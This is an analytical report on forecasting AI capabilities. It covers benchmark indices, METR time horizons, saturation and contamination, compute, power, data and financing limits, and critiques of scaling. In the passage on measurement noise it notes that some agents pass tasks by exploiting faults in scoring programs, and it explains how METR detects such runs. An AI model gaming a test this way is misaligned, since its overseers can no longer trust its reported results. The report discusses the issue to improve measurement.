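No single benchmark works for both weak and strong models. Strong models all get nearly full marks on an easy test, and weak ones all fail a hard test. Epoch AI gets around this by using models that have taken several tests to link the tests together, much as an examining board puts students who sat different papers on one scale. Its formula for the expected score is:

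score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores, so a model can get an ECI value without being tested on every benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

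Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1 at 142.3. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, at 167. That may no longer be the highest score, since Zvi's *AI #196* mentions newer releases from OpenAI and Google in November. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The two measures can be checked against each other. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. METR's own figure for the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the models that METR had measured.

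It is also hard to tell from a single index whether a model has become more general. Kearns found that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract underlying abilities from benchmark scores, the main "ability" is often a proxy for model size. He studied a public leaderboard rather than the ECI, but the ECI also reduces many kinds of performance to one dimension, so a large gain in programming could raise it even if other skills did not improve.

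Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to both measures. He argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so a score can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If he is right, nobody can say in general whether AI progress is speeding up. A planner can still estimate when models will pass a fixed threshold on a measure, provided that measure has been rising regularly.

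### Extending the trend

Time horizons fall close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates, so they double at roughly regular intervals. The doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. METR (2026) released an enlarged set of 228 tasks in January and used it to find doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America gives four months, which is between METR's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

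Suppose a planner wants to know when models will complete software tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. That is 13.9 times the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6. Since 2 multiplied by itself 3.8 times is 13.9, the horizon has to double 3.8 times. Counting forward from February 2026 gives the dates in the middle column:

| Doubling time | If the true starting point was 66 hours | 12 hours | 5.3 hours |
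|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | June 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| Four months | July 2026 | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| 196 days | October 2026 | February 2028 | October 2028 |

The other two columns start from the ends of METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the same model. The dates in the 66-hour column have already passed, and METR's older tasks could not have shown whether any model met them.

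Every date in the table falls before the continuation claim's deadline, the end of 2028. The claim's threshold of 160 hours is also nearly the same as the table's. But the table covers only software, and the claim also requires success in two other fields.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar forecast in January 2026. She expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The 12-hour result came out within weeks, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

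The recent pace may not last, however. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay, predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning stops being cheap to expand. METR reports that an exponential curve fits the data far better than a straight line and that it has seen no slowdown, but this doesn't settle whether growth will slow, because the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential.

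By contrast, data that include unreleased models suggest faster progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were added. A trend fitted only to public models can therefore lag behind the actual frontier. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

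### How far off the date could be

Most of the uncertainty in the 12-hour figure comes from a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results give little evidence of where its ability ends. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as warning, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

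The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from its old set of 170 tasks to the new one, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for more error in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That would shift the dates in the table by about three and a half months at the fastest rate and almost eight months at the slowest. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder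 tasks to stronger testers.

Some agents earn a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find these runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Counting a cheating run as a success inflates the horizon, but counting it as a failure may understate the horizon, since the agent might have solved the task honestly had it been unable to cheat. With so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could noticeably change the estimate, so planners should ask for the horizon calculated both ways.

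The 50 percent success rate is also too low for many jobs. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, at most a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so a planner who needs 80 percent reliability should add about six months to the dates at the fastest rate, eight at the middle rate and thirteen at the slowest.

Requiring higher reliability pushes the date back much further. A fourfold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons implies that k is 1 in METR's formula. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would then reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. This figure is only a prediction from the formula, because METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. An agency that cannot easily check a model's work may need 99 percent reliability, though 50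 percent may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

### Hard tests that fell within months

Test designers have tried to stay ahead by writing problems they expected AI would fail to solve for years. The ARC Prize Foundation builds its ARC-AGI tests from puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, by working out an unfamiliar rule. When it released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the best publicly available reasoning systems scored below 10 percent. In February 2026, Google announced a verified score of 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same test.

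ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It tests whether a system can work out what to do in small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best model at launch scored 0.5 percent, Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but the corrections cannot explain such a large rise.

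The ARC Prize Foundation published a second ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9 percent, on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model was the same, but it ran with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7 percent score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, while the 99.9 percent score came from one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

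The standard score is the right one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with its rivals. An official judging what a capable user could do with the model should look at the higher score, because such a user would choose the better harness. The foundation did not claim that either result amounted to AGI, though its president, Greg Kamradt, called the model "a meaningful step change" in a comment on OpenAI's launch page.

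### Recognizing a failing benchmark

A benchmark is saturated when strong models all score near the top even though they differ on other tests. METR's warning sign was a sharp rise in the upper end of a confidence interval. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and FrontierMath Tier 4 did so in only 14 months. Harder replacements usually have fewer tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

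Contamination occurs when test questions leak into training data. The usual sign is that a model does much better on old public questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, or does worse when testers reword a familiar problem. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping test sets private, with strict access controls, and using benchmarks that add new questions every month.

Faulty questions are harder to spot from scores alone. When several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, that is a good reason to check the answer key. Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, cheating was too easy or the scoring was wrong. Faulty answer keys can also help reveal contamination. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, an honest expert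 should score about 90 percent, and a model that scores 98 percent has probably seen the key.

Weak construct validity means that a test does not measure the ability it is meant to measure. The clearest sign is that scores fail to predict performance on the real job. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that time horizons have this weakness. METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no cooperation with other people, and rarely penalize mistakes. He concludes that results on these tasks provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

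Naam supports the complaint with estimates based on data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. An extrapolation from ECI scores gives horizons more than 30 times as long. The comparison is rough. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, and the human times in METR's tasks are longer partly because its testers did not know the projects. Even so, a gap that large is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of how agents will perform at office work.

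Witkin's conclusion is still too sweeping, because success on real work is also rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The benchmark overstates the level of ability, but the upward trend it shows is real. The benchmark is probably a better guide to cyberattack, where success is easy to check, than to most staff work.

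### What uneven results say about generality

In OpenAI's research work, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Differences between fields are likely to be larger than those between technical jobs at one company. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

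The weakest results come from work that requires judgment. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planners therefore can't apply a time horizon measured on software tasks to intelligence analysis or diplomacy.

AI may be improving quickly even in fields where it is still weak. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the trend holds in areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth there from different starting levels. If AI's time horizon in a field were one-hundredth as long as in software, it would reach software's present level in a little over two years if it doubled every four months, or in nearly seven years if it doubled once a year.

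For judging generality, the rate of improvement in fields where models are weak matters more than the average score, which gains in programming alone can raise. An agency could choose five or six kinds of work that it does, including some that only an expert can grade, and measure a separate horizon for each every few months. The evidence so far supports expecting broader ability across tasks that a program can check, but work that depends on judgment has been measured too few times to fit a trend.

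## Checking the supply of chips, power, data and money

Forecasts based on past trends assume that developers' compute will keep growing at roughly the recent rate. A planner can check that assumption against four things developers need: chips, electricity, data and money. For each, it helps to know how much there is now, how fast the supply is growing, which limit comes next, how developers could get around it, and what would show that it had started to slow them down.

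### How fast training runs have grown

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs). That is roughly 850 times as much as was used for Chinchilla.

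Developers achieved this growth by using more and better chips and training for longer, and most of it came from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar rises by 49 percent. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed growth. With a flat budget, a developer's compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030:

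| Limit | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the delay as data pass through the network's layers and between chips. It limits how much computation a training run can do in a given time, however many chips the developer adds. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit reached, followed by chips.

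Epoch AI raised the estimate in September 2025. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of publication. Counting from Grok 4, that is 5 × 10^29 FLOP, 2.5 times the earlier estimate. Epoch AI found no compelling reason for this growth in compute to stop before 2030.

Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, is more cautious. It argues that the leading developers cannot keep quadrupling their compute every year unless AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. The 2024 study left aside whether anyone would pay for such runs, and the 2025 report assumed that investment would keep growing. The newsletter examines the investment itself, so it is the better guide for plans that extend beyond 2028.

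### From chips to a finished run

A planner can check claims about training runs with one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. As an example of what to expect, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the chips would have performed about 10^26 operations. The run took 4 × 10^25 operations, which implies a utilization of 40 percent. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak once networking and cooling are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW).

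The table applies the same method to a data center operating now and to the run that Epoch AI projects for 2030. It counts newer chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Colossus 2 for 100 days | A run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 16,000 | 1.1 million | 27 million |
| Operations per second, each | 10^15 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
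| Utilization | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Length | 72 days | 100 days | 270 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Power, with cooling | 27 MW | 1.3 GW | 12 GW |

Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, has more computing capacity than any other data center. Epoch AI projected the figure of 1.1 million for July 2026. In 100 days, the site could complete a training run nearly eight times the size of Grok 4's. Fivefold annual growth since Grok 4's release in July 2025 would require a run of about 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, so this one site is almost enough to stay on trend. But xAI would have to devote the whole site to one run, and it has rented part of it to Anthropic.

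The 2030 column works backward from a run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP. Like Epoch AI, it assumes that developers will switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and that chips will do 28 percent more work per watt each year. It also assumes that the run lasts nine months. At 20 percent utilization instead of 40, the run would need twice as many chips and twice the power.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the power their computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, ranked first in November with 1,037 megawatts (MW), ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW. With cooling included, Colossus 2 needs more power in total, about 1.3 gigawatts (GW) compared with about 1.2 GW for New Carlisle, because Epoch AI generally assumes less overhead at Amazon's sites. The 2030 run would need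 nine or ten times as much power as either site. New Carlisle has less computing capacity than Colossus 2 even though its computing equipment can draw more power, so planners should not use megawatts alone to compare sites with different chips. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. A single run that needs 27 million would require more than that entire supply. But at the 2.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI projected in 2025, the world's stock would exceed a billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. The run would then use about 2 percent of the total, roughly the share that a frontier run takes today.

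That projection depends on manufacturers keeping up their pace. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

In 2024 the main limits on chip manufacturing were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. A shortage of either delays finished chips even if the processor factories have spare capacity. Planners should therefore follow memory makers' expansion plans as closely as Nvidia's sales.

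Buying from other chip designers eases dependence on Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. But TPUs also need packaging and memory, so they do little to relieve a shortage of either. Efficiency helps more, as the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

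The leading developers may run into a different limit first, because they have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

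Some signs of scarcity have already appeared. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in early 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand. Anthropic then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing from xAI, a direct competitor. These are shortages of compute for serving customers. A developer can protect its training runs by serving fewer customers, but it gives up revenue.

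### Power

The record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, the largest site would have about 3.6 GW of computing equipment by the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with about 2.3 GW. The gap may mean that growth is slowing, but Epoch AI lists planned sites only after construction has started, and some centers go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

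A 12 GW run would need only about 1% of the United States' roughly 1,200 GW of generating capacity, but getting that much power to one place would be difficult. Large aluminum smelters, among the most energy-intensive facilities before AI, need about 1 GW. The nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia shared about 5 GW in 2024. Epoch AI thought that a single campus or local network was unlikely to get more than 10 GW by 2030, so the run in the table would probably have to span several regions.

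Developers can work around a local power shortage by spreading a training run across distant sites. Google probably trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, and Epoch AI estimated that a developer could assemble between 2 and 45 GW this way by 2030. The sites would need very fast connections, but Epoch AI expected these to be easier to obtain than the power.

Developers can also generate their own electricity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to build and run off-grid energy systems. New gas or solar generation takes three to five years from the decision to build it. Buying the output of an existing plant is quicker but can provoke a dispute. When Amazon sought 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300 MW,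 arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

The price of power is unlikely to stop developers. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so leaving them idle could cost more than buying expensive power. Developers will often pay extra for a site that already has permits and a grid connection.

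Construction time may be a harder constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build, which leaves longer gaps between increases in scale. xAI finished its first Colossus site, which needs around 300 MW, in 122 days, while data centers of more than 1 GW typically take one to three years. The same article projected that Meta's Hyperion site would be finished in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's November list gives a completion date of 2028, so builders can evidently shorten some schedules. Planners should worry if completion dates start slipping at many sites at once, or if finished buildings sit unused for lack of electricity.

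### Data

The indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text in 2024, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by 50 percent by 2030. A training run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 1.3 quadrillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. That is more than the web could supply in one pass, even before developers filter out low-quality text. If half the compute went to reinforcement learning, pretraining would need about 0.9 quadrillion tokens.

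Developers can increase the supply of training data by training on the same text several times and by adding images, audio and video. Epoch AI estimated that these additions would bring the supply to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how much low-quality text is worth using or how much a model learns about language and reasoning from video.

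Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could matter more. In reinforcement learning, a developer puts the model in an environment with tasks, tools to attempt them and a way to score the results. The model's attempts then become training data. Epoch AI argues that this lets developers turn compute into data, so training runs can grow much faster than the supply of human text. It thinks human-written text may run out by 2030, but expects that data in general will not.

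This is a reasonable extrapolation from reasoning models, but no one has shown that it works at the scale projected for 2030. It also depends on automatic scoring, which works much better for programming than for political analysis. For political analysis, developers will probably have to buy specialist data or pay experts to grade the answers.

A data shortage would therefore affect some fields more than others. Scores in mathematics and programming could keep rising while progress stalled in fields where a program cannot check the answers.

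### Money

AI capital expenditure, mostly on chips and data centers, was set to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3 percent of US GDP. Spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centers, has been growing by about 70 percent a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors.

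The developers' own revenue is much smaller. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. These figures aren't directly comparable with the trillion dollars, because the chips will last several years and most of them serve other users. Still, revenue has to grow very quickly to justify the spending. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that developers would earn hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if revenue kept tripling each year.

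The hardware for the 2030 run would also cost hundreds of billions of dollars. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for 1.1 GW, so 12 GW at the same rate would cost about $380 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, which would bring the total to $600 billion. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the cost at $200 billion. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, projects from the spending trend that a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It describes the first figure as barely plausible and argues that probably no one would pay the second unless AI had become far more capable.

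Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) shows how a developer can buy computing that its own funds could not cover. Anthropic's expansion attracted nearly $50 billion of debt, much of it when the company's annualized revenue was around $9 billion. For the chips, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will cover losses on up to $30 billion of the debt, though its liability is limited. Google gives similar support to the data centers that will house the chips.

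Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The case supports that conclusion for the next round of building, but 87 percent of the chip debt relied on Broadcom's promise. Most of the debt Broadcom backed pays 5.75 percent interest, while the rest of the chip debt pays 8.5 percent and is repaid last. The Information argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck, citing McKinsey's projection that data centers could need 156 GW by 2030, at a cost of about $7 trillion. Both views can be right, since lenders may finance the best-known developers but not everyone who wants to build.

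Spending could also collapse. Axios describes a problem with margins, in which a developer has to spend more on compute as it wins more customers. Developers also have to order capacity before they know what demand will be. If revenue growth faltered, lenders might refuse new loans just as the hyperscalers had come to depend on them. Debt guarantees from Broadcom and Google would be little help, because both companies profit from the same demand and could lose money at the same time as Anthropic.

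The best argument against a glut is that recent evidence points to a shortage. Rental prices for chips have risen, when a glut would normally push them down. Customers have run into limits, and Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026. But strong demand in 2026 is weak evidence of strong demand in 2029, when the bills will be much larger. Planners should watch for falling rental prices, canceled data center leases and higher interest rates on the debt that funds this spending. Existing chips would remain even if spending collapsed, and Epoch AI notes that even flat spending would keep adding to the world's stock for years.

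Governments could in theory pay for later steps. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) describes a disagreement between people who want governments to coordinate massive investments and those who think private companies can raise enough. Given the sums involved, both governments and companies seem unlikely to sustain the present pace for long. According to Epoch AI, once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP.

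### How slower compute growth would delay capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth would do to time horizons. In their model, a system's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Slower growth in compute therefore has two effects: training runs grow more slowly and algorithms improve more slowly. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, so the model reduces to one equation:

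future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so cutting compute growth from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year halves the rate (2.2 multiplied by itself is about 5). A horizon that had doubled every four months would then double every eight. If budgets stopped growing and only chip performance per dollar improved, at 49 percent a year, the doubling time would be about 16 months.

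Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of different sizes built with the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared. The gains leveled off slightly at the highest levels of compute. Adjusting for models trained on too little data for their size raised the share of variation explained to 95 percent. Most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

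They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, a model with a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer because higher reliability comes later on any trend, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

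These delays are probably too long for software. The forecast starts from a seven-month doubling time, and horizons have recently doubled faster than that. If models reach one-month software tasks in 2027 or early 2028, as most of METR's recent figures imply, they will do so before the assumed slowdown. The forecast also assumes that compute, not research labor, limits how fast algorithms improve. If AI systems could make major discoveries without more compute for experiments, progress could continue even as compute growth slowed.

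The difference between reliability levels matters more for planning than the exact dates. An attacker who can try repeatedly may get a useful capability before compute growth slows, while an agency that needs dependable results could wait years longer. If compute growth slows, planners should therefore not postpone defensive work by the same amount.

### Deliberate restraint

Developers and governments can also choose to slow down while chips, power and money are still plentiful. Such a choice is harder to forecast from trends than a shortage, because someone can make or reverse it in a day.

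The US government used this power in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for nearly three weeks over security concerns. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the restrictions were export controls and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company about them. OpenAI delayed its Sol model after consulting the government but has since released it. Axios calls the delay "voluntary", and the quotation marks are its own.

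Restrictions like these delay access without necessarily delaying the technology, because a developer can keep training and using a model that it is not allowed to sell. A pause in training also interrupts development, but the setback may be smaller than it seems. If a developer's compute is quadrupling each year and its new chips keep arriving, it will have about 40 percent more compute after a three-month pause than before. A long pause is more costly. Anthropic, for example, would still owe payments on its five-year leases, and lenders might hesitate to finance the next data center.

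Restraint in one country also leaves rivals free to catch up. According to Axios, GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is in the same performance tier as the most expensive American models. Z.ai's founder predicted that China would match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. If he is right, the United States could gain months if it stopped on its own, but probably not years.

Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to their country's best models, and American officials have held preliminary talks about restricting Chinese access to American models. A smaller state that depends on foreign models could lose access to them even if the best models keep improving. When a developer or government announces a pause, planners should record whether it covers training, internal use or release, who can lift it, and on what conditions.

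## Testing the arguments that the approach will stall

Plentiful chips, power and money will help only if developers can keep turning them into more capable models. Critics of large models give five main reasons to doubt that they can, but most of these critics argue that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence, not that its gains will stop. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), for example, accepts that scale has brought gains and predicts that more of it will produce "broader narrow intelligence" rather than a plateau.

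### Predicting text and modeling the world

Yann LeCun argues that to plan, a system must predict what its actions will do. A model that learns to predict the next word learns how people write about the world, which differs from how the world responds. He concludes that such a model will plan badly, however large it gets. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* similarly contrasts human knowledge, which comes from interacting with an environment, with a language model's, which comes from the positions of tokens in text.

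The first step is hard to dispute, and researchers have tested the second. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes two of the experiments. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later study, transformer models learned to give almost flawless driving directions for New York City, but the street map implied by their answers was full of impossible routes. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Learning to predict can therefore produce a model of the world, but accurate predictions don't prove that the model is a good one.

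LeCun's conclusion also depends on developers training models only to predict, but they now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards models for outputs that work. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* argues that this training is disproving critics' claim that language models are glorified autocomplete.

Tests of planning support this in part. In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University gave models puzzles about stacking blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 63 percent, and the reasoning model o1-preview solved 98 percent. When the researchers replaced the familiar words with meaningless ones, the ordinary models scored below 5 percent and o1-preview dropped to 53 percent. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a conventional planning program. GPT-5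 solved fewer problems when the words were disguised, but the drop was smaller than in earlier tests.

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore false in general, though their planning still depends too much on familiar wording. The argument remains stronger for physical work, since Bengio and colleagues list reasoning about physical space among the things leading systems do poorly. The argument is also about whether scaling is enough, since LeCun's own claim was that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs."

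A good test would change the environment after a system has learned it, for example by closing roads or altering how a tool behaves. The result would support LeCun's argument if agents built on language models kept failing after such changes while a system built on his design adapted at similar cost. So far, the evidence from ARC-AGI-3 counts against him, because scores have risen rapidly on its tasks, which require systems to work out an unfamiliar environment.

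### Learning after release

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to starting from human text. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that intelligence consists of pursuing goals and learning from what happens. A language model instead learns to predict what a person would say next. Its weights stay fixed after release, so it cannot learn from its own successes and failures.

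Patel had made a more practical version of the argument that June. He had tried models on small jobs such as tidying interview transcripts and rated their work about five out of ten. A new employee might start at the same level but would improve with feedback over several months. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, and said nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were.

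The usual reply is that models do learn after training. A model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its instructions, and an agent can keep a file of corrections. Developers also release new versions every few months and can train them on the experience of many users at once, which no employee can match. These methods work for knowledge that someone can write down. But METR found that people new to a project take much longer than those who know it, which suggests that a lot of useful knowledge never gets written down.

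Researchers have tried updating the weights directly. In 2025, a team at MIT built SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own study material about a new text and then trains on it. This raised the model's score on questions about the texts from 33.5 to 47 percent. But as the model absorbed more texts, it did worse on the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers who retrain on a schedule can reduce forgetting by mixing in old data, but doing this after every working day would be expensive.

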